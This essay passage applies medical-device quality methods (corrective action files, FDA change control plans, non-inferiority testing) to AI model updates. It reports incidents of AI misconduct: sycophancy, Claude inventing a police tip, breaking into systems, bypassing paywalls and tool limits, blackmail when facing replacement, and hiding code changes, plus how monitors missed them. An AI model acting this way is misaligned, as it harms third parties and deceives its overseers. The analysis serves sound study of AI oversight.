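Another way to reduce negative flips is to use an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several models. Suppose that one X-ray's scores across training runs follow a normal curve, with a mean one unit on the correct side of the threshold and a standard deviation of one unit. A single run then misreads the image 16% of the time, and the chance of a negative flip, where the old run is right and the new one wrong, is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 13%. Averaging nine runs cuts the standard deviation to a third of a unit and the chance of a negative flip to about 0.1%.

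Running nine models also takes nine times as much computing for every X-ray. Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed ELODI, a method that trains a single model to imitate an ensemble and so keeps much of the benefit. For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% when updating from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

None of these methods removes negative flips completely. A strict reading of the Task Force's guidance is therefore unreasonable for a product judged by its rate of errors, because every update makes somebody worse off and the X-ray company could never release one. It would be more sensible for doctors to grade the harm in the 60 old errors and the 30 new ones, and for the company to apply its requirement to each group of patients separately. If the update corrects errors on children's wrists but starts missing broken hips in the elderly, the extra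 30 correct readings are not enough on their own to justify releasing it.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A corrective and preventive action (CAPA) file records how a problem was discovered, what the company did immediately, why the problem happened, what the company changed, and whether the change worked. AI developers outside medicine don't have to keep such files, but some of their public incident reports contain much of the same information.

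In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The sycophancy was a nonconformity in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it.

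OpenAI detected and contained the problem quickly. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night and started a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

A week after the release, OpenAI published what it called an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It could have tested this by repeating the training without the ratings, but it did not report doing so.

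Ford's "eight disciplines", a problem-solving method used widely in the car industry, has investigators ask both why a fault occurred and why inspection missed it. OpenAI answered the second question much more fully than the first. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results and user feedback over the testers' impressions.

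Most of the promised changes therefore concern inspection. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow behavioural problems to block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to refine the training techniques and system prompts, without saying how. A factory that improves only its inspection will keep making and scrapping bad parts. That might be acceptable for OpenAI, since discarding a fine-tuned candidate costs far less than discarding a pretrained model.

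Neither post includes an effectiveness check, which is unsurprising so soon after the event. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. This is useful evidence, and producing it required the kind of measurement that was missing in April. But GPT-5 was a new model, and OpenAI had not published a target beforehand, so the figure does not show whether the new release procedure would stop another bad update to an existing model.

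### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

The faults that Anthropic had in August and September 2025 should be among the best candidates in AI for the classical procedure. The weights of its Claude models were fine, but its servers were running them incorrectly. These were production faults, like a badly installed pump, and engineers could look for them in ordinary code.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces each of the three bugs to a particular change. The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected less than 1% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it much worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a peak of 16%. The second bug was a wrong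 setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

The third bug affected how servers choose the next token. A server first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper compiler fault that the workaround had hidden for eight months. The fault made the approximate method return wrong results for some inputs.

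The December workaround was a correction, and removing it was reasonable if the rewrite had dealt with the cause. But the problem had two causes, and the engineers had found only one of them.

The remedies also resembled those used in factories. Engineers corrected the routing, reversed the faulty setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which should catch the second fault if it returns.

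Detection was the weak step. The first bug ran for about four weeks before Anthropic opened an incident, and in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for reports that helped isolate the bugs. The symptoms differed between server types, and Claude often recovered from an isolated bad token, so evaluations did not show much. Even a purely mechanical fault can be hard to find if its only visible sign is a small change in the quality of answers that vary anyway.

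Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes and was monitoring the fixes, and it closed the incident on 17 September. Five days is a short period for an effectiveness check, and there is no criterion for success in the log. The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems.

Seven months later, Claude Code also declined in quality. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, one of which was the harmful limit on the length of replies. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from a conversation that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish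 them from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

Whether this was a recurrence depends on how the problem was defined in the 2025 file. If it was defined as "customers notice a loss of quality weeks before we can confirm it", rather than "servers choose the wrong tokens", then it recurred and an auditor would reopen the file. However, the 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 ones were in the Claude Code product, which the earlier measures may not have covered. The Global Harmonization Task Force asks investigators to review earlier investigations to see whether an apparently new problem is an old one with an ineffective solution.

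### Claude's actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was an appeal for information about the murder, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

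Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a limit on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and notified each government agency involved.

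Detection was slow again. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who had never seen the tip because it went to spam, called the delay unacceptable. Pump makers usually hear about failures from customers, but here the people affected didn't know anything had happened, so only the developer's own monitoring could have found the problem.

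As a containment measure, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This reliably stops the harm but also prevents the company from testing how its models behave on the real internet.

The cause is only partly clear. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". An investigator could record the missing instruction as the root cause and add a line about forms. That would probably prevent another false tip from this task, but it would not stop a model from working around a paywall, so a careful investigator would ask why a model would invent evidence in a murder case unless told not to.

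Anthropic had already investigated causes more deeply after four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have been isolated from the internet but were not. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points midway through its test and made it clearer that the systems were real, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

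Both explanations point to real causes. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, and it controls that isolation. But the next misconfiguration will be in a different place, so the company also wanted a model that behaves well when isolation fails. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause.

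Anthropic found that the problem had declined in newer models. It built a simulated test that recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The Task Force recommends verifying a preventive action in a similar way, by creating the conditions that would cause a nonconformity and confirming that it does not occur. By that standard, 30% is a clear failure, though a large improvement. Anthropic was also cautious about the figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated.

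Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. The false tip came six weeks before that post, so it is not evidence that these measures failed. It does raise doubts about how the company had defined the problem, because a check for escapes may not detect a model that has permission to use the internet and uses it to lie.

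Any investigation includes determining how far a nonconformity extends. In the Task Force's example of the rough tubing, investigators inspected every other available lot. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three break-ins. A fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as severe. Few factories could re-examine so much of their past output, but a developer can because every action leaves a text record. The search was still limited to the kinds of problems Anthropic had specified.

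The October file has no effectiveness check yet, but it does have a closing condition. Bot Mutiny reports that live internet access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". A quality auditor would want "reliably" defined as a number and the behaviours listed before the test. Anthropic's September results support this, since its new live monitors caught the behaviour in the earlier incidents, but another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

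### Failures that developers can measure

In all three incidents, the developer's tests did not measure the fault well enough before it reached the outside world. A fault seems much easier to correct once it can be measured well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic do the work of alignment researchers. The agents worked on ten failures that researchers could already measure, including deception and sycophancy, and reduced them in small open models. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

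This is good evidence against the claim that learned behaviour is too entangled to correct. An agent given a score to improve can try a remedy, measure the result and try again, many more times than a person would have the patience to. The agents did not need a complete explanation of each failure, just as Shewhart's engineers could stabilise a process without fully understanding the metal.

The result is weaker evidence about large models and provides no evidence about failures that nobody knows how to measure. Like any benchmark that engineers use repeatedly, the effectiveness check also needs a separate test that the agents have not used while searching.

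### Whether a fix outlives the next model

BD's change to its factory, whatever it was, applied to every pump the factory made afterwards. A fix to one model's weights doesn't carry over to the next model if that model starts from random weights. The next model will have the same fault unless the developer also changes something it reuses for each model.

In Anthropic's tests, which were set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios when someone planned to replace it, according to The Jerusalem Post. After Anthropic changed its training, the blackmail stopped with Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not return in later releases. This looks like a successful and lasting corrective action, with its effectiveness checked across several new models.

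Whether the corrective action can be closed also depends on how broadly the problem was defined. Anthropic has since described other ways in which AI agents work against their instructions, such as altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. The fix has held if the original problem was blackmail, but the corrective action should stay open if the problem was that models sometimes pursue aims of their own. Blackmail is also a well-known test by now, and a model that recognises the test may behave better there than elsewhere.

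The test is the part of a remedy most certain to last. Anthropic has added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks, and it can run that exercise on every future model, however it trains the model. Software engineers have similarly long written a test for each bug they fix and run all of these tests before every release.

Such a collection of tests becomes harder to use as it grows because false alarms accumulate, as they do with many control charts. With 200 independent tests that each wrongly fail a good model 1% of the time, about 87% of good models would fail at least one. Engineers would soon get used to dismissing failures. The developer can rerun failed tests under a rule fixed in advance or require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but requiring stronger evidence makes real faults easier to miss.

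Changes to data and reward signals last only if engineers keep them in the training recipe. Anthropic found that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement in its newer models. An engineer who later removes those environments to save computing time could bring the fault back, just as removing the December workaround exposed the compiler bug. The record of the corrective action should therefore include the purpose of each addition.

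Faults can also return through material a developer keeps in stock, as BD's weak bezels did. Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to give misaligned answers, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the trait, even though the researchers had filtered them. This happened only when both models came from the same or a closely matched base model, as models from one company often do. A developer that withdraws a faulty model should therefore find out which training sets contain its output.

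## Predetermined change control: approving retraining in advance

Suppose the X-ray company has added children's images to its training data, and the new classifier finds the fractures that the old one missed. Hospitals in the United States may still have to wait for it, because the FDA authorised a particular version of the device. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company normally needs to make a new submission before it can sell the changed version.

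The rule suits pumps, which are slow and expensive to change, but software is much easier to change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In its maker's evaluation, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly cleared) of 89%. The maker might well have improved both figures by training on more scans. But the FDA then authorised only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, so each significant improvement needed its own review.

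An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data while people use it, whereas a locked algorithm stays the same. A classifier that its maker retrains every quarter falls between the two, because each version stays locked until the next one replaces it.

While a retrained classifier is under review, children at 500 hospitals miss out on any improvement because the old one is still in use. Skipping the review is risky, though, because changes made after release caused most of the 1990s software recalls that the FDA analysed.

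The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking the agency again, much as operators can adjust a steriliser within its validated range.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed this approach for machine learning in a discussion paper in April 2019. A manufacturer would submit a list of anticipated changes and an "algorithm change protocol" for ensuring that each one was acceptable. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the FDA had not specified what a protocol should require, and that a company would benefit from listing as many changes as the agency allowed.

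Congress provided explicit legal authority for predetermined change control plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change consistent with its authorised plan, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and may require the manufacturer to notify it if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C is not limited to AI. *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, covers a later FDA draft on such plans.

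The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the current version dates from 18 August 2025. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) says the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The FDA's summary of the new version (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025) lists the same three parts of a plan as before. Brown and Szewczyk, in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), report that the new version includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 version did.

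Both versions contain recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The 2024 version cites clauses of the old American quality rule, but since February 2026 most of the corresponding requirements have been in ISO 13485.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "We will improve the classifier as new techniques become available" would be too vague. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type to improve performance, and adding new sources of input, such as another make of scanner. A plan can also cover some changes in how people use the device, such as retraining it for a subgroup of the patients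 it already serves.

The X-ray company's change control plan could list quarterly retraining, two additional scanners and improved sensitivity for children. If the FDA has authorised the classifier for patients over two years old, retraining it for older children stays within the original population. The FDA would expect a new submission if the company extended the classifier to babies, because they are outside that population.

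The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will make and test each change. The first of its four components is data management. The company states where new images will come from, which ones it will exclude and how it will decide whether an image really shows a fracture. It has to keep the test images away from the engineers who train the model, and these images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. If the company plans to reuse test images, the FDA wants to know how it will stop engineers from gradually learning about them. The company should also explain how newer images will supplement or replace older ones, so that test results reflect current patients.

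For retraining, the company identifies which parts of the program may change and justifies any change to the model's architecture. It also names the trigger, which could be a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign that the data have drifted.

In the performance evaluation, the company sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before it has any results. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. It also tests aspects of performance it did not mean to change, because raising sensitivity can lower specificity.

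Finally, the company describes how it will install updates, tell users about them, revise the label and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests considering whether users may decline an update and whether the company can restore the previous version. Doctors need to know about updates because even a better classifier makes some errors that the previous one did not.

The third part of the plan is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device with each individual change to the unchanged device and weighs the benefits and risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Three optional changes can produce eight versions of a device, including the original, while ten can produce 1,024. The FDA doesn't ask for a test of every combination, but the number of combinations is a good reason to keep the list of changes short.

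The plan depends on the manufacturer's quality management system. The FDA must refuse a plan in an application for premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, if the manufacturer's production methods do not comply with the quality rule. If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, its device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to have it seized. The manufacturer can, however, decide not to make a planned change.

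### An alarm for intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care program that monitors signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

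To pass a non-inferiority test, the manufacturer has to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and the manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 episodes of instability. The original detects 910 and the retrained version 905. They disagree on 75 episodes, of which the original alone detected 40 and the new version alone detected 35. The standard error of the difference is about √75/1,000, or 0.87 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the change in sensitivity is

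−0.5 − 1.645 × 0.87 ≈ −1.9 points

This is within the margin, so the new version passes. With only 250 episodes and the same proportions, the lower bound would be about −3.3 points and the version would fail. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by running a test too small to detect a loss.

In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained program meets both criteria. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without another submission.

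In the second scenario, the false-alarm rate and sensitivity are the same as before, but the program can now, unexpectedly, predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. This is a sensible way to handle a behaviour that nobody specified, since the ability may be valuable but the manufacturer has tested the program only as a detector.

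The retraining method also has to match the plan. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the source of correct answers) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though its plan listed the retraining.

### Failed tests and automatic updates

The FDA wants each protocol to include a commitment that if a new version does not meet its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, such as a technician loading the test images at the wrong resolution.

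This exception is reasonable, but the guidance does not limit the number of retests, so a careful manufacturer would set a limit in its protocol to avoid retesting until it gets a pass. An unlucky seed should not qualify for the exception, because the variation between seeds comes from the manufacturer's retraining method, which is part of the plan. The protocol should therefore state how many models the manufacturer will train for each update and how it will choose between them.

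The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, which software makes without human review. It acknowledges that these are more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change, and recommends discussing the plan with the agency first. For example, a manufacturer could let the intensive-care program move its alarm threshold only within a set range.

Updates can be the same everywhere or adapted to each site, as in the FDA's ventilator example. Local adaptation makes testing harder. Suppose the X-ray company's classifier adapted separately at 500 hospitals, and every adapted version was unacceptable. If each version had a 5% chance of passing its test anyway, about 25 hospitals would receive an unacceptable one. Each hospital would also have far fewer fractures to test on than the company has in total.

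### Few devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised predetermined change control plan. The FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023.

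The researchers also looked for four elements in each plan. They found a list of modifications in 90%, a modification protocol in 83%, a plan for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. The FDA expects every plan to have a protocol and an impact assessment, so it is surprising that some seemed to lack them. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing elements may be in the full plans but not in the public summaries. Among the plans that covered notification, 70% used the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the program's interface and 30% used direct correspondence.

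Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. Manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience does not seem to be the main obstacle. The researchers concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers".

Timing may explain part of it, because the final guidance appeared almost two years into the three-year period, after many of the manufacturers had designed their devices and submissions. Writing a plan is also wasted work if the manufacturer never makes the changes, and some manufacturers may not intend to retrain. The review process could be another reason. If a manufacturer and the FDA cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan, and a company eager to start selling could easily do so.

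The count also does not show how well the plans work, because it includes every manufacturer with permission to update its device, even those that have not released an update.

### The European rule on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act contains a shorter version of the same idea. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

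Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The article does not mention systems that engineers retrain by hand, but the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned, so planned manual retraining should normally be exempt too.

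The main difference from the American system is who must agree to the plan. The FDA reviews each plan before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, the provider of a program for ranking job applicants carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the planned changes are safe. The Act also requires less detail. The documentation must describe the changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but the Act has no equivalent of the FDA's advice to test each version against both the original and the latest one.

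Regulators elsewhere may move closer to the American approach. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document for agencies that want to introduce predetermined change control plans.

### How acceptable updates can add up to a worse device

A non-inferiority margin permits a small loss in performance. If a manufacturer compares each update only with the version before it, every update can lose up to the full margin, and these losses can add up. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A drug slightly worse than the standard treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison for the next drug, which may be slightly worse again.

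Feng and colleagues studied the same problem in software that predicts or diagnoses. They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. With a margin *ε*, this means

new score ≥ old score − *ε* on every measure, and new score > old score on at least one

Suppose *ε* is 0.05, and a classifier starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. Each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the two measures take turns:

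| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8500 | 0.8500 | | |
| 1 | 0.8250 | 0.8625 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 3 | 0.8125 | 0.8500 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| 20 | 0.7250 | 0.7250 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

Every two updates lower both measures by 0.0125, so if all 20 pass, both fall from 0.85 to 0.725. Each update is truly acceptable compared with the one before, so larger tests would not prevent the decline.

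Comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, because neither measure was then better than 0.85. Stopping the decline this early depends largely on requiring an improvement. If the manufacturer had to show only non-inferiority to the original, the decline could continue until the seventh update, when sensitivity would fall to 0.7875.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could cause this kind of decline unintentionally, by simplifying a model to make it cheaper or easier to interpret, or by repeatedly overfitting to its training data. They also note that drug companies have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, because competitors struggle to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

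### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues tested six policies in simulations. In each round, a manufacturer proposes a new model, and the policy approves or rejects it using data that arrive after the proposal. The "fixed" policy never approves an update, and the "blind" policy approves them all. "Baseline" compares each new model with the original, while "reset" compares it with the latest approved version. The last two policies, BAC and BABR, require a new model to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and they also limit errors over time.

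An approval counts as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The table gives the highest expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds and the sensitivity at the end. Each figure is an average over 50 repetitions.

| Policy | Slow decline: bad approvals | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
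|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.00 | 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697 |
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 15.00 | 0.711 |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 |
| Reset | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| BAC | 0.00 | 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.00 | 0.777 | 0.00 | 0.799 |

In the slow-decline simulation, the manufacturer proposed models that followed the alternating pattern above for 200 rounds. The reset policy approved an average of only about nine updates, because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to demonstrate with limited data. Even so, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by a similar amount.

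The baseline policy did worse in the second simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved every ten rounds. Because the original model had a sensitivity of only 0.697, a new model could lose most of the later improvement and still beat it.

The FDA's advice to compare each version with both the original and the latest one covers both of these failures, but a model can still lose most of an earlier improvement. Suppose a classifier improves from 0.85 to 0.92 on both measures and then starts the alternating decline. Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, and comparison with the original does not stop the decline until the twelfth update. By the tenth, both measures have fallen to 0.8575. Comparison with every approved version would have stopped the second update. A question in the FDA's appendix concerns performance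 relative to "previously validated versions, including the original version", so a manufacturer could reasonably add its best earlier version to the comparison.

An unacceptable model can still pass by luck even when it is compared with more versions. If a manufacturer proposes 15 unacceptable models and each has a 5% chance of passing, it can expect 0.75 bad approvals. BAC therefore has an error budget, which Feng and colleagues set at 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds. If the budget is spread evenly, each unacceptable model has about a 1.3% chance of passing. The manufacturer gets the budget back as old tests leave the window.

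BABR works similarly but increases the budget when a new version proves superior to an earlier benchmark version. Feng and colleagues considered increasing it after every approval instead, but a manufacturer could then raise its budget by switching back and forth between two models that were each acceptable compared with the other.

Strict policies delay good updates. In one simulation, every proposed model was 4% better on both measures than the latest approved version. All the policies that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 0.80 by the end, but the average over the 20 rounds was 0.753 with BAC, 0.771 with reset and 0.790 with blind approval. A lower average means more missed diagnoses before a better model is approved. Feng and colleagues also found that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested a thorough expert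 review of the device every couple of years, with an automated policy handling the updates in between.

Bio-creep could also pass from one company to another. Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under section 515C, the manufacturer must compare its device with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under a plan. This prevents a gradual decline in one company's device from becoming another company's starting point. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes, the modified device can also serve as a comparison. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether changes made under the plan were adequate, although it does look at the device's current performance.

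### When the patients change

The simulations in the table assume that the patient population stays the same, but a change in that population is one of the main reasons to retrain a model. Feng and colleagues therefore also simulated a case in which performance varied over time and every proposed model was worse, on average, than the one in use.

BAC still worked when all the models got better and worse together, with at most 0.02 bad approvals per window. It failed when the models had their good and bad periods at different times, because a worse model could then look better when tested. Final sensitivity was 0.633 with BAC, compared with 0.773 for a manufacturer that never updated.

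This could happen to the X-ray company. Its hospitals may see more older patients with broken wrists in winter, when people slip on ice, and more children who have fallen off bicycles in summer. A classifier that is better at older patients' wrists could win a comparison in January but be the worse choice in July. The company could collect test images over a full year, but this would delay each update. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the models' ranking is reasonably stable before using either BAC or BABR.

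Drift can also make a comparison with the original device too lenient. Suppose the original classifier found 90% of fractures when the FDA authorised it, but finds only 80% among today's patients. A new version that finds 78% is within a 5-point margin of the original's current score and will be acceptable if its specificity has improved, even though it misses more than a fifth of fractures. The company therefore needs a minimum sensitivity as well as a margin. It also has to run the original version on today's images, because comparing the new version's current score with the original's old score would not separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of the change in patients.

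### Planned changes to general-purpose models

A developer of general-purpose models would have trouble writing the first part of a plan, the list of changes. The X-ray company can list its changes because its classifier has one intended use, and the FDA expects planned changes to stay within that use. A chatbot has no single intended use, and its next version may have new data, a different architecture and abilities that its developer discovers only after training. A medical device manufacturer that wanted to advertise such an ability would need a new submission, as with the alarm that learned to predict instability. Under the same rule, a general-purpose developer would need one for nearly every major model.

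The modification protocol is easier to adopt. Before training an update, a developer can choose what to measure, what margins to allow and which earlier versions to compare against, and can commit to withholding the update if it fails. This is most realistic for small updates to an existing model, such as another round of fine-tuning or a new system prompt. The commitment would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before that release. A developer that has such a test can compare each update with the least sycophantic earlier version as well as the latest one, to keep sycophancy from increasing a little at a time.

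The rule for acceptable updates also needs changing when there are many measures. False alarms would block good updates, and the requirement to be superior on at least one measure would become almost meaningless. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is exactly as good as the old one on 40 independent scores. If it has a 5% chance of appearing superior by chance on each score, it has an 87% chance of appearing superior on at least one. The chance is lower if the scores are correlated, but a developer would still do better to protect a few important measures and name in advance the one it expects to improve.

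In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices built on generative models, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. It was responding to a varied group of products. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, mentions tools that give patients information and systems that can initiate clinical orders. The Chamber supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. These criteria could also help set non-inferiority margins, with a much smaller permitted loss of performance for a system that orders drugs than for one that explains a leaflet.

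There is no agreement yet on the rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice. According to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, American and British regulators are both working on frameworks better suited to these products.

A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's language model cannot describe in advance changes that the other company has not announced. If the developer replaces the model, the manufacturer may not know what data the new one was trained on or what else has changed. The manufacturer could negotiate a contract that keeps one version available for several years, and test each replacement under its own protocol before switching. The device would then be locked between updates, like the quarterly X-ray classifier, but the developer would decide when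 to withdraw the old version.

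## Management standards for AI and practitioners' objections

A company that builds a product on another developer's language model may want evidence that the developer handles changes and failures properly. It can ask whether the developer holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 to support Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a documented quality management system.

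### Two standards for AI

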